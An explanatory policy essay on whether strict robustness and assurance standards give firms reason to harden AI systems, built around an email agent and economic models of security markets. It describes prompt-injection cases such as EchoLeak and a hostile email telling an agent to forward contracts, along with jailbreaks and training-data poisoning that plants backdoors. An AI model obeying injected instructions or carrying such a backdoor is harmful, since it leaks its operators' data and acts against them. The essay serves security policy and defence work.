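# Do High Standards for Robustness and Assurance Give Firms an Incentive to Harden AI Systems Against Adversaries?

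## What is a hardened AI system, and what are high standards supposed to do for it?

Hardening an AI system means changing it so that deliberate attacks on it succeed less often or do less damage. The work costs money and can make a product slower or more awkward to use, so a firm needs a reason to do it. Some policy writers argue that a large buyer, especially a government, can give firms that reason by setting demanding tests of how well AI systems withstand attacks. Firms would then compete to pass the tests, and their products would become harder to attack.

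The example used throughout is a firm that gives an AI agent access to its email. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools as well as answering questions. This one reads incoming messages, searches old ones and the firm's shared files, and drafts and sends replies. It saves the staff a good deal of time, but it also has access to the firm's secrets and reads text from any stranger who knows the email address.

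### How attackers get at an AI system

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, divides attacks into input attacks, which manipulate what goes into a finished system, and poisoning attacks, which corrupt the process that produces the system.

In the standard example of an input attack, someone puts a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and the vision system of a self-driving car classifies it as a green light. The system has learned patterns of pixels from example photographs. These show stop signs in sun and shade and from many angles, but they cannot show every possible arrangement of tape. This gives the attacker a standing advantage, because he can look for an arrangement that breaks the learned pattern. The weakness is not a programming mistake that a patch could correct. The email agent has the same weakness if it sorts mail, because a fraudster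 can reword a message until the agent classes it as harmless.

In a poisoning attack, the adversary slips material into a developer's training data. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave under particular conditions but look normal otherwise. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, cites an October 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into a model with 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed did not appear to grow with the size of the model. Mahmood also describes how a lone researcher put a backdoor into DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model, by altering text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later collected as training data. The firm with the email agent cannot see any of this because it bought the model ready-made.

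Prompt injection is the attack that should worry that firm most. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, to make it act against its user or operator. Language models receive both instructions and data as text and cannot reliably distinguish them. A stranger can therefore send an email containing an order to find the latest contract and forward it. Something close to this was possible in Microsoft's Copilot assistant until researchers found the flaw, known as EchoLeak, in mid-2025. An attacker could send what looked like an ordinary business email, and when Copilot processed the text embedded in it, it would gather private data and send it to a server the attacker controlled. Antivirus software and firewalls did not help, because the message contained only text. Mahmood reports that researchers have hijacked every frontier model this way. US government testers got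 hijacked agents to copy out entire cloud file systems and to send personalised phishing emails to everyone in a user's contact list.

In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. An employee might get the email agent to write a convincing fake invoice by saying it is for a fraud-awareness exercise. That invoice would probably harm somebody outside the firm, whereas a prompt injection usually harms the firm itself, so a self-interested buyer will care more about prompt injections than jailbreaks.

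### What hardening consists of

Developers can do some hardening during training. They can show a model many attacks and reward it for ignoring them, though this works best against attacks that resemble the examples. They can also guard against poisoning by filtering the training data and tracking where it came from. Mahmood points out that the filters must miss almost nothing, because there is so much data and an attacker needs so few bad documents.

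A separate program can also filter what goes into and out of the finished model. For example, it can screen the agent's incoming mail for suspicious instructions, or its outgoing mail for confidential material. Attackers respond by rewording their attacks to get past it.

Firms can also limit what the agent may do, on the assumption that some attacks will get through. Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. If an email agent can open only one person's inbox and needs approval to write to outside addresses, a hijacker can steal little. Sandboxing also limits the damage by isolating the agent from the rest of the firm's systems.

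A hardened system also monitors the agent. It logs each action, and a second, cheaper AI model can watch the agent and flag odd behaviour for a person to check. Having people approve every action instead is slow and expensive, and they tend to start approving whatever the agent proposes.

Hardening is a matter of degree, and none of this makes a system completely safe. Mahmood cites an experiment in which red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) used prompt injection to extract sensitive information even with all the existing defences switched on. Hardening is also divided between the developer, who controls the training, and the customer, who often decides how much access the agent gets. A standard that binds only the developer therefore leaves out some of the most effective measures.

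### Robustness, assurance and the kinds of standard

Robustness is how well a system keeps working as intended under unusual or hostile inputs. Hostile inputs matter most here. The European Union's AI Act has provisions on both robustness and cybersecurity, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret them as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance.

Assurance is the evidence that justifies confidence in a system's robustness, such as test results, design review or proof. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), defines it as "grounds for justified confidence", a definition taken from an international engineering standard. That standard calls for stronger grounds the more heavily people depend on the system.

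Robustness and assurance do not always go together. An email agent might resist nearly every attack although nobody has tested it, and another might have extensive test results that happen to omit the one attack that works. Buyers cannot observe robustness directly, so they have to rely on assurance and hope that it reflects how robust the system is.

Here, a "standard" means a stated requirement with a way of judging whether a product or firm meets it. For the email agent, a standard might require that no more than one in a hundred prompt injections gets confidential data out. A test is the procedure for measuring that share, called the attack success rate. For example, a red team might send the agent a thousand emails containing prompt injections and count how many cause a leak. The rate is much more informative if the team uses adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence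 they face, as a real adversary's would be. Tests can target the safeguards as well as the model. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes testers who make the AI component fail through a simulated backdoor attack and then check whether the monitor detects the failure.

Certification is a statement by an independent body that the product or firm meets the standard. Self-attestation is the same statement made by the supplier, with no outside check. A purchasing rule is a requirement that a supplier must meet to win or keep a buyer's contract, and it can be based on any of these. A rule that requires a signed self-attestation and one that requires surviving a hostile test are both "security standards for procurement", but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect.

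*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, makes a similar distinction. It compares US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, health care and payment cards, and treats the requirement, the checking, the enforcement and the capacity of whoever runs the regime as separate parts. Regimes in which one of these parts was weak got less compliance.

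### The argument in five links

With those terms in place, the case for high standards is a chain of five claims. Any of them could be false.

1. *A buyer sets a demanding test.* Buyers may lack the expertise to write one, or may settle for an easy one so that enough suppliers qualify. Mitch and colleagues warn that where firms can choose whether to take part, very strict requirements could drive them away.
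2. *Hardened products pass more often than unhardened ones.* This fails if the test rewards documents, or attacks that every firm has already seen. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used to check compliance missed known vulnerabilities, and certificates went to firms with serious unresolved weaknesses.
3. *Passing wins business.* The contract may be small beside a firm's other revenue, or the buyer may waive the rule when it wants a particular product. And if every rival passes too, a pass gives nobody an edge.
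4. *Firms respond by investing in hardening.* They will look for the cheapest way through the test, and that may be something else. They may also decide that the customer is not worth the expense and leave.
5. *The improvement spreads to other customers.* A supplier can build a hardened version for the government and go on selling the old one to everybody else.

The argument depends on every claim in the chain, so someone can find each one plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones hold. The government then gets a hardened product with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The firm with the email agent, which is waiting for the improvement to spread, benefits with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

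The chain also treats passing a test, gaining an advantage over rivals, and making a product harder to attack as separate outcomes. Writers on this subject often conflate them, although evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

### Who has made the argument

Although the full argument sounds familiar, relatively few people have made it. More often, people claim that testing builds trust and that trust speeds adoption. This claim is about how buyers will behave, and it can be true even if no supplier hardens its systems.

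The best-known text in this area is *Building Trust Through Testing* (2020), by Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Gabrielle Chefitz, all of the consultancy WestExec Advisors. Open Philanthropy contracted the work for $540,000, according to its February 2020 grant record, *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*. The foundation's aim, as described in its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, is more work on methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI, and more awareness of how hard that is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised the report as arguing that a robust system of testing would increase confidence in military AI and so accelerate its deployment. The summary does not mention competition among suppliers.

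At the launch, which CSET hosted, Flournoy did focus on the adversary. "The adversary gets a vote", she said, and she urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to invest in red-teaming. Haines came closest to the incentive argument when she asked, without answering, whether the Pentagon could meet high standards in a way that "actually promotes innovation as opposed to stifling it".

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) framed the trust argument as a warning that if AI systems routinely fail, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. This implies that unreliable products lose sales, which is one step in the argument that high standards give firms an incentive to harden their systems. But NSCAI assigned the work on reliability to government, through federal research money, new testing at the Pentagon, and standards and metrics from the National Institute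 of Standards and Technology. It did not predict that suppliers would compete to pass the tests or meet the standards.

Others proposed purchasing rules. The Belfer Center wanted compliance with AI security practices to be a precondition for selling AI systems to the government, and mandatory for high-risk private uses. Such rules would compel firms to comply, so they don't depend on competition between firms. In its *Response to the DOD RFI on Defense Industrial Base Adoption*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called for Pentagon-wide standards of robustness, security and transparency for the large models the Pentagon acquires. It also asked the Pentagon to fund testing tools that industry neglects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that demand alone will produce them.

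Mahmood's main promise is faster adoption. One of the paper's proposals is that the Pentagon make anti-poisoning standards a condition of its AI contracts. Mahmood also discusses incentives more than the earlier writers do, often to explain why firms hold back. An AI company that pays for strong controls on its own internal agents has less to spend on better models than its rivals do. A standard that binds everyone would remove that disadvantage. Mahmood concedes that a Pentagon rule would not reach every company, so the paper also proposes that Congress set minimum standards for all large developers. This suggests that Mahmood doubts the improvement would spread by itself.

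Mitch and colleagues state the mechanism most clearly. Eligibility for government contracts makes compliance more valuable, which helps a firm justify its security spending. Shared requirements also give firms less competitive reason to skimp on security, provided they trust that their peers are held to the same ones. However, the study is mostly about how developers protect their models from theft and sabotage, which is a different problem from stopping an email agent from obeying a stranger's message. The mechanism is plausible, but the study's cases do not measure its effect, and the researchers had too little public data on security performance to say which regimes produce the best security.

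Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a January 2026 article by the law firm, makes the strongest claim that the incentive already works. It says the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules became "a valuable competitive edge" for defence contractors that invested early in meeting them, and the firm expects a similar effect as Congress extends such rules to AI. The article names no contractor and gives no figures, and Freshfields sells advice on this kind of compliance. Even if true, the claim supports only the link between passing and winning business. The same article mentions a steady run of Justice Department settlements in 2025 with companies that had won contracts and accepted their security requirements without doing the work to comply.

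Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls the science of assurance a collective good that competition will not supply fast enough, because competition rewards companies for building more advanced models. On that view, Congress has to pay for the research, since a purchasing rule cannot require tests for properties that nobody yet knows how to measure.

The main opposing view is that firms will respond to a demanding standard by producing paperwork and tuning their products to the test, neither of which will stop an attacker who tries an attack the test doesn't cover. Compliance also costs small firms proportionately more, so the standard may keep new competitors out of the market.

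## When does it pay a firm to harden a product?

A firm has two ordinary commercial reasons to harden a product. Customers may pay more for a product that resists attack, and the firm may lose money when an attack succeeds. Both reasons tend to be weak in security markets, and purchasing rules are meant to add a third.

### Buyers cannot see what they are paying for

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows how good a particular car is. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars with a quality of 1 or less. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. Cutting the price doesn't help,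 because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price p, the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth only 3p/4 to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) used the same reasoning to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. A customer comparing two email agents can see their prices and how well they draft replies, but not how each would react to a hostile email that nobody has written yet. If he can't tell which agent is hardened, he will pay the same for both, and the developer who spent money on hardening gets nothing for it. Used cars already exist when their owners decide whether to sell, but developers choose how secure to make a product, so they will probably never build the good one.

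Anderson and Moore point out in *Information Security Economics* (2008) that security can be even worse than a market for lemons, because the vendor often doesn't know how secure the software is either. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop of industry, academic and government specialists. Several participants thought that organisations may prefer not to look for flaws in AI systems because those flaws attract so much attention. A hostile test would therefore be useful even if it changed nobody's incentives, since it would produce information that neither the vendor nor the buyer had.

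Akerlof listed some remedies that markets develop on their own, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Guarantees put the risk on the seller, but software sellers have mostly avoided giving them. The National Academies' 1991 chapter *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* described standard licences for packaged software that offered little more than a replacement disk, a repair or a refund. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere, but only if they find out that the product failed. If a competitor obtains a firm's contract through the firm's own email agent, the firm may never learn how.

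### Other people bear much of the loss

Even a well-informed buyer would pay only for the protection he needs himself. In Anderson's example, a computer user might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect his own machine, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. A hijacked email agent that sends phishing messages to everyone in its user's contact list imposes such a cost on those contacts.

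Cash machine fraud shows how much it matters who pays for security failures. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Anderson's later essay *The Threat* reduces the problem to a case where "Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure". These countries differ in other ways too, but the cash machine comparison is good evidence that spending more on security doesn't always make a system more secure.

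AI agents fit the pattern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that acts on poisoned information and causes a loss to the other party in a deal, who could not check how well the agent's owner controlled it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

The developer of a model also has different incentives from the firms that build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer selling access to several competing firms. The firms pay for accidents. The developer pays for none of them directly, but it can charge more for a safer model, so it has some reason to invest in safety. But it must bargain over the fee and gets only part of what the extra safety is worth.

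In the model, the size of the shortfall depends on the developer's bargaining power, φ, and on how well its general safety training carries over to each customer's task, ρ. If customers pay by subscription and also do some safety training of their own, the developer invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit. For example, if φ and ρ were both one half, the developer would invest a quarter of that amount. Customers generally invest more than the amount that would maximise industry profit because they compete with one another.

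Tsoy's model has only one developer, and it covers accidents that become rarer as training data grows, which are an easier problem than attackers who adapt. Still, it gives a reason to impose some requirements on developers even when their customers already care about security.

### What suppliers reported in 1991 and 2025

The 1991 committee interviewed several hardware and software vendors, who said that security was hard to sell. Managers were reluctant to pay for it. Vendors heard customers say which security features they would like, but not that they would refuse to buy a product without them. One vendor marketed essentially the same operating system in two ways, stressing its functions to single users and its security to firms with networks.

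An official rating did not help much either. The Orange Book, the Pentagon's criteria for rating the security of computer systems, had little appeal outside government contracting, partly because of its military associations and jargon. One customer told a sales representative that he didn't need what the Orange Book required. He then listed, in his own words, access controls and auditing features that it covers extensively. This suggests that some customers wanted what the rating covered but were not drawn to the rating itself.

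The committee added that a vendor who brought out a secure product ahead of its competitors had "only a year or two to charge a premium" before customers expected the new features as standard. This benefits customers but hurts the first vendor. If hardening costs $20 million and the premium brings in $8 million a year for two years, the first vendor loses $4 million, so each vendor has a reason to wait for a competitor to go first.

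The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), by contrast, describes assurance as "table stakes" for today's large commercial suppliers, meaning that they need it just to compete. According to the report, dominant firms in some critical markets treat assurance as a top business concern, and their senior executives regularly attend to it. The report also says that secure development processes are now the norm at large software vendors.

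The same committee found that security vulnerabilities would have "no perceptible impact" on the market position of defence contractors. A contractor faces no competition once it has won the contract, and the Pentagon rewards it for delivering on time and meeting the specification. Contracts often treat fixing vulnerabilities as extra work at extra cost, so a contractor can earn money by fixing a weakness but would have earned nothing for avoiding it.

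Both committees relied on their members' experience. The 1991 committee also drew on interviews, and described the available market data as limited and of questionable quality. The 2025 committee also drew on expert briefings, and said that hard data were scarce. Neither measured whether more secure suppliers sold more. People from large software companies also have some incentive to believe that their industry takes security seriously.

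Both accounts can be right. In 1991 a vendor typically sold a product and left the customer to run it, whereas a cloud company runs the system itself and loses business when the system fails. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers minimum levels of service and pays penalties if it falls short, so Alice bears some of Bob's loss. But those promises cover measures such as uptime and response time, which customers can easily observe. A quiet theft of data is much harder to notice, so the 2025 account is probably better evidence about reliability than about hardening.

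This finding also complicates the case for purchasing rules. The committee found the weakest incentives in the market where the customer is the government, the buyer that advocates want to set the tests. A large budget evidently isn't enough to create those incentives, and the buyer also has to make contracts depend on security.

### A simple model of the decision

The following model is an illustration, and none of its figures comes from a real firm. Let pH be the chance that a hardened product passes the buyer's test and pU the chance that an unhardened one passes. Let m be the profit from contracts that require a pass, and c the extra cost of hardening. A firm that hardens expects to earn pH × m − c, and a firm that doesn't expects pU × m. Hardening pays if

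(pH − pU) × m > c.

The difference pH − pU is the test's discriminating power. With m at $50 million, pH at 0.9 and pU at 0.3, hardening brings in an extra 0.6 × $50 million, or $30 million. If hardening costs $20 million, the firm should do it. Here are that case and three in which the incentive fails, with money in millions of dollars.

| Case | pH | pU | m | Gain from hardening | Cost | Does hardening pay? |
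|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, firm rule | 0.9 | 0.3 | 50 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Firms tune products to the test | 0.9 | 0.7 | 50 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Excessive standard | 0.3 | 0.05 | 50 | 12.5 | 20 | No |
| Buyer waives half the contracts | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25 | 15 | 20 | No |

Suppose that tuning the product to the attacks in the test costs $2 million. The firm then expects $33 million from tuning, $25 million from hardening and $15 million from doing neither. It will tune its product, pass most of the time, and sell the government an email agent that still obeys strangers who use new attacks.

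The excessive standard gives a firm too little incentive to harden because hardening adds too little to the product's chance of passing. In relative terms, the test distinguishes hardened from unhardened products better than in the good case, since a hardened product is six times as likely to pass rather than three times. But a firm cares about the absolute difference in its chances, and when even a hardened product will probably fail, the firm will probably pay for hardening and get nothing in return.

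Waivers reduce m. If the buyer will take a product whether or not it passes, the firm earns that money either way, so the money gives it no reason to harden. With the figures in the good case, hardening pays as long as m is above $33.3 million, so the buyer could waive up to a third of the contracts before the incentive disappeared.

The wider market also affects whether hardening pays. Suppose hardening earns a firm b without any rule, through a price premium or avoided losses. The rule then has to cover only c − b. If b is $8 million, the remaining cost is $12 million, and hardening pays even with the excessive standard or the waivers, though still not when firms can tune to the test. Purchasing rules are therefore most likely to work on firms that were already close to hardening. Where quality is hidden and outsiders bear the losses, b is near zero, and the rule has to cover nearly the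 whole cost.

For AI products, c may be large. A participant in a workshop reported on by Musser and colleagues said that adding a machine learning model takes two lines of code, while "adding defenses can take hundreds". Fixing a flaw may require retraining the model, and the retrained model may perform worse on ordinary tasks. c also includes lost sales to customers who wanted the faster or more permissive version.

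### When every rival passes

A firm can have good reason to harden its product even if doing so gives it no advantage over its competitors. Suppose five suppliers each have $50 million of profit at stake, and all of them harden. Each expects 0.9 × $50 million − $20 million, or $25 million. None has gained on the others, and all are worse off than without the rule, when each would have earned the full $50 million. But a firm that stopped hardening would expect only $15 million, because the buyer would probably exclude it. So all five keep hardening, though they may well complain about the rule.

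The incentive here comes from the threat of exclusion, so that threat has to be real. The committee wrote that vendors in 1991 had little incentive to produce systems that could earn a rating, because the lack of rated products had not detectably hurt sales. Even government agencies that nominally required a rating tended to buy whatever was available, so m in the model was close to zero.

A rule that binds every supplier lets each of them pass some of the cost of hardening on to customers, while a firm that hardens alone and raises its price risks losing them. A National Academies committee wrote in 1991 that regulation can put vendors on an "equal footing" in this way, citing passenger restraints and emission controls in cars. Few buyers had demanded them, but manufacturers installed them in every car once the government required it.

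But exclusion gives a firm no reason to exceed the pass mark. A supplier whose product already passes comfortably can ignore the rule unless the buyer also favors higher scores.

### Certificates as signals

Purchasing rules could also help by showing other customers which products are good. Michael Spence's theory of signalling describes how this could work (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001). In his best-known example, employers can't observe a job applicant's ability, but they can observe education. If able people find education easier, they will get more of it, and employers can infer ability from a degree even if the applicant learned nothing useful.

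A certificate can signal security only if it costs less to get for a hardened product than for an unhardened one. Suppose a certificate is worth $10 million in extra sales. The developer of a hardened agent can get it for $3 million, while the developer of an unhardened one would have to spend $30 million on repeated attempts. Only the first developer gets certified, so customers can trust the certificate. If tuning then cuts the second developer's cost to $5 million, both get certified, and customers can no longer use the certificate to tell which agent is hardened.

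*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that audits and certificates have value as signals because they are "costly to fake". This is right if a certificate costs more for a firm that hasn't hardened its product than for one that has. If every applicant pays the same large sum, the certificate gives customers very little information about which products are hardened.

In Spence's example, the degree reveals a difference that already existed. A certificate could likewise identify the safest existing products without making anyone improve theirs. A certificate leads to hardening only if developers can change their product's quality and hardening is the cheapest way to get certified.

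This depends a good deal on who does the evaluating. For the Orange Book, the US government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the European scheme that followed, and later under the international Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories to evaluate their products. Anderson argues that this gave vendors a reason to look for the most lenient laboratory. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the Common Criteria approach and found none of them satisfactory. Disputed cases are likely to be worse than average, so his experience doesn't show how common the problem was. Anderson and Moore say that some schemes are so badly run that approved products are "less secure than random ones". In such a scheme the discriminating power would be negative, and a customer would do better to avoid certified products.

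### Minimum standards

If customers can't identify the bad products, a rule can remove them. Hayne Leland worked out the economics of this in a 1979 article on licensing. Suppose the government bans the sale of cars with a quality below 1 in Akerlof's car market. At a price of 2, owners now offer every remaining car. The average quality of these cars is 1.5, which is worth 2.25 to a buyer, so buyers are willing to pay that price. The ban has revived trade in the better half of the cars, including the very best, which previously had no market.

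Leland found that such a standard is more likely to do good when customers care a lot about quality and sellers can supply it cheaply. It hurts customers who would have been content with lower quality at a lower price. He also warned that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, because keeping people out raises its members' incomes.

Uri Ronnen described a different mechanism in 1991, in which a minimum standard that binds only the worse of two firms can raise the quality of both firms' products. The firms sell products of different quality, and customers can see the difference. The standard forces the worse firm to improve, which makes its product a closer substitute for the better one. The better firm then improves its own product to keep the two different enough to avoid a price war.

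Ronnen's result depends on customers being able to see quality, whereas Leland's standard is useful because they can't. In the market for AI agents, a pass mark alone would probably produce Leland's effect, while an effect like Ronnen's would require published scores. Tsoy finds that a minimum standard below current practice changes nothing for AI suppliers, a higher one raises investment in safety, and a very strict one may drive firms out of the market. That result assumes perfect enforcement, and in a different model, a weak minimum standard lowers safety.

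### Can strict rules make firms more competitive?

A more optimistic argument comes from environmental policy. Michael Porter, a Harvard business economist, proposed in 1991 that well-designed environmental rules can push firms into innovations that recover the cost of complying, and sometimes more. Economists now divide this Porter hypothesis into three versions. The weak version is that regulation leads to innovation, the strong version is that regulated firms end up more competitive, and the narrow version is that flexible rules encourage innovation better than rules that dictate a method.

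There is much better evidence that environmental regulation increases innovation than that it makes firms more competitive. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the best recent review, combined 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. It also supported the narrow version of the hypothesis. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) gathered 103 publications and reported "little consensus" about how often innovation pays for itself.

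A 2008 study by Lanoie and colleagues tested both links. It found that regulation raised spending on research and development but had a negative net effect on business performance, according to *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024). National conditions also seem to matter. In *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, Mansouri and Tounsi (2026) found that environmental taxes increased productivity and research spending in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones.

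Advocates of high standards for AI need only the weak version, since the public gains if firms learn to harden their products, whether or not the firms profit from it. The strong version would make it easier to persuade industry to accept the policy, but nobody should count on it. Even the weak version is less certain for AI security than for pollution, because a regulator can measure what comes out of a chimney, and smoke doesn't adapt to a filter the way attackers adapt to defences. Firms can tune to an environmental test too, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. With AI security, firms could tune to a test without deception, by training against the attacks they expect it to include.

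### Do incumbents want strict rules for the wrong reasons?

Large firms sometimes ask for strict regulation, which should make people suspicious. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 that a firm can profit from something that raises its own costs if its rivals' costs rise by more. The rivals then charge more or sell less, and the firm's extra revenue can exceed its extra cost.

The hardening model shows how this could happen. Suppose a small supplier has only $15 million at stake but faces the same $20 million cost as other firms. Hardening would gain it 0.6 × $15 million, or $9 million, so it won't harden and will probably lose the business. If two such suppliers leave and a large rival takes over all their contracts, the rival has $80 million at stake and expects 0.9 × $80 million − $20 million, or $52 million. That is slightly more than the $50 million it would earn without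 the rule. If only one leaves, the large firm expects $38.5 million and would prefer no rule. A large firm's support for strict standards may therefore depend on how many competitors it expects them to remove.

Firms have used security to limit competition before. Anderson describes printer makers that built in cryptographic checks to detect other companies' toner cartridges. When a printer detected one, it quietly produced worse copies. Anderson and Moore argue that software companies tend to offer too little security while they are trying to dominate a market and more than necessary afterwards, in a form that makes it hard for customers to leave. Akerlof also warned that the institutions that solve the problem of hidden quality can become concentrations of power.

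A bad motive can still produce a good rule. If the suppliers who leave were selling email agents that any stranger could hijack, the rule has served its purpose, even if a large competitor lobbied for it and welcomes the result. The objection is stronger against costs that don't make products more resistant to attack, such as paperwork, test fees and a requirement to use a method the incumbent owns.

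A government can reduce those costs. Suppose $8 million of the $20 million goes on testing and documents and $12 million on hardening itself. A medium-sized supplier with $25 million at stake gains $15 million from hardening before costs, so it would drop out if it had to pay the full $20 million but stay in if the government paid the $8 million. Musser and colleagues similarly urged governments to go beyond writing standards and provide test beds or enable audits. The buyer can also specify the result it wants, such as a maximum attack success rate, and let suppliers choose how to reach it.

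This wouldn't save the smallest supplier, which would still have to spend $12 million on hardening to gain $9 million. The government might reasonably accept losing that supplier, but it can't accept losing many. A buyer with only two suppliers left can hardly risk failing one, so it is likely to start granting waivers, and then the firms that did harden will have spent the money for nothing.

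## How strict must a standard be, and which firms must it bind?

Most AI products are made by at least two firms, though the hardening inequality is written as if there were only one. One firm builds a general-purpose model, and another adapts it into a product such as the email agent. Either firm can do some of the hardening or leave it to the other, so a standard's effect depends on which firm it binds as well as how strict it is.

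In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) present a model in which a weak standard that binds only the adapter can make the final product less safe than no standard at all.

### The order of moves and the payoffs

The regulator moves first and announces two floors, or minimum levels of safety: θG for the builder's model and θD for the adapter's finished product. A floor of zero means no regulation. The two firms then agree to split the revenue, with a share δ going to the builder and 1 − δ to the adapter. Next, the builder brings the model to a safety level β0. The adapter sees β0 and raises the product to a final level β1, which can't be lower than β0. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety. The firms' payoffs are

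UG = δrβ1 − c0β0² for the builder, and

UD = (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)² for the adapter.

In each formula, the first term is the firm's share of the revenue and the second is the cost of its own safety work. The constants c0 and c1 determine how expensive that work is. The cost rises with the square of the amount of safety, so a firm's second unit costs three times as much as its first. Either firm can abstain, and then there is no product and both earn nothing.

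### A worked example

Let r = 4 and c0 = c1 = 1, with δ fixed at 0.5 for now. Each firm then receives 2 for every unit of final safety.

The adapter moves last. Adding x units of safety earns it 2x and costs it x², so it does best by adding 1 unit, whatever the builder has done. Each unit the builder adds therefore raises final safety by a full unit, so the builder also does best by adding 1. Final safety is 2, and each firm earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

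Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 1.6 for the adapter alone, below the product's current safety of 2. If the builder stops investing, the adapter must reach 1.6 by itself. That costs the adapter 1.6² = 2.56 out of revenue of 3.2, leaving it 0.64, so it still participates rather than abstain and get nothing. The builder collects 3.2 and spends nothing, which beats the 3 it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.6. Without the floor, the builder would have earned only 2 by not investing, because the adapter would have added only its usual unit.

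By the same reasoning, adapter-only floors (θD) between 1.5 and 2 reduce safety here, while lower floors change nothing. If the builder stops, it earns 2θD, which is more than 3 only if θD is above 1.5. The adapter will do all the work only if 2θD − θD² is at least zero, which holds up to a floor of 2. At exactly 2, the builder still stops, but the adapter has to restore the original level of safety and earns no profit.

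Here are the results for several combinations of floors.

| Floors | Builder's level, β0 | Final safety, β1 | Builder's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Adapter 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| Builder 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| Builder 1.2, adapter 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some safety floor below the unregulated level will backfire if it binds only the adapter. They also prove that a floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, because any product that reaches the market has to meet it.

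A strict adapter-only floor therefore raises safety, but the adapter bears the cost. With a floor of 2.4, the builder does just enough to keep the adapter from walking away and takes all the profit. The builder's payoff is highest, at 6.75, when the floor is 4.5. A builder that lobbies for strict rules on its customers may be trying to shift its safety work onto them.

Binding both firms gives the same final safety of 2.4 and leaves both better off than with no rule. A simple agreement would not have achieved this. Once the builder had supplied 1.2, the adapter would stop at 2.2, because it would earn 3.4 there and only 3.36 at 2.4. The builder would then earn 2.96, less than without the agreement. The floors hold both firms to their commitments, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms openly call for regulation.

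In this example, the regulator could triple the safety of the product without leaving either firm worse off than it was at the start. If the regulator raises the floors while keeping the adapter's at twice the builder's, both payoffs rise until the floors reach 2 for the builder and 4 for the adapter, where each firm earns 4. The payoffs fall back to 3 when the floors reach 3 and 6.

### How general is the result?

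The example holds the revenue split fixed, which makes backfiring look more likely than it is. In the full model, the firms agree on the split after they know the floors, and they can choose one that keeps the builder investing. Suppose the floor is 1.6 and the builder's share is 40%. The builder would normally supply 0.8 units, at a cost of 0.64. If it stopped, it would save 0.64 but lose 0.64 in revenue, so it would break even. With any smaller share, it would keep investing and final safety would stay at 2. If the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit, only floors between about 1.75 and 2 backfire.

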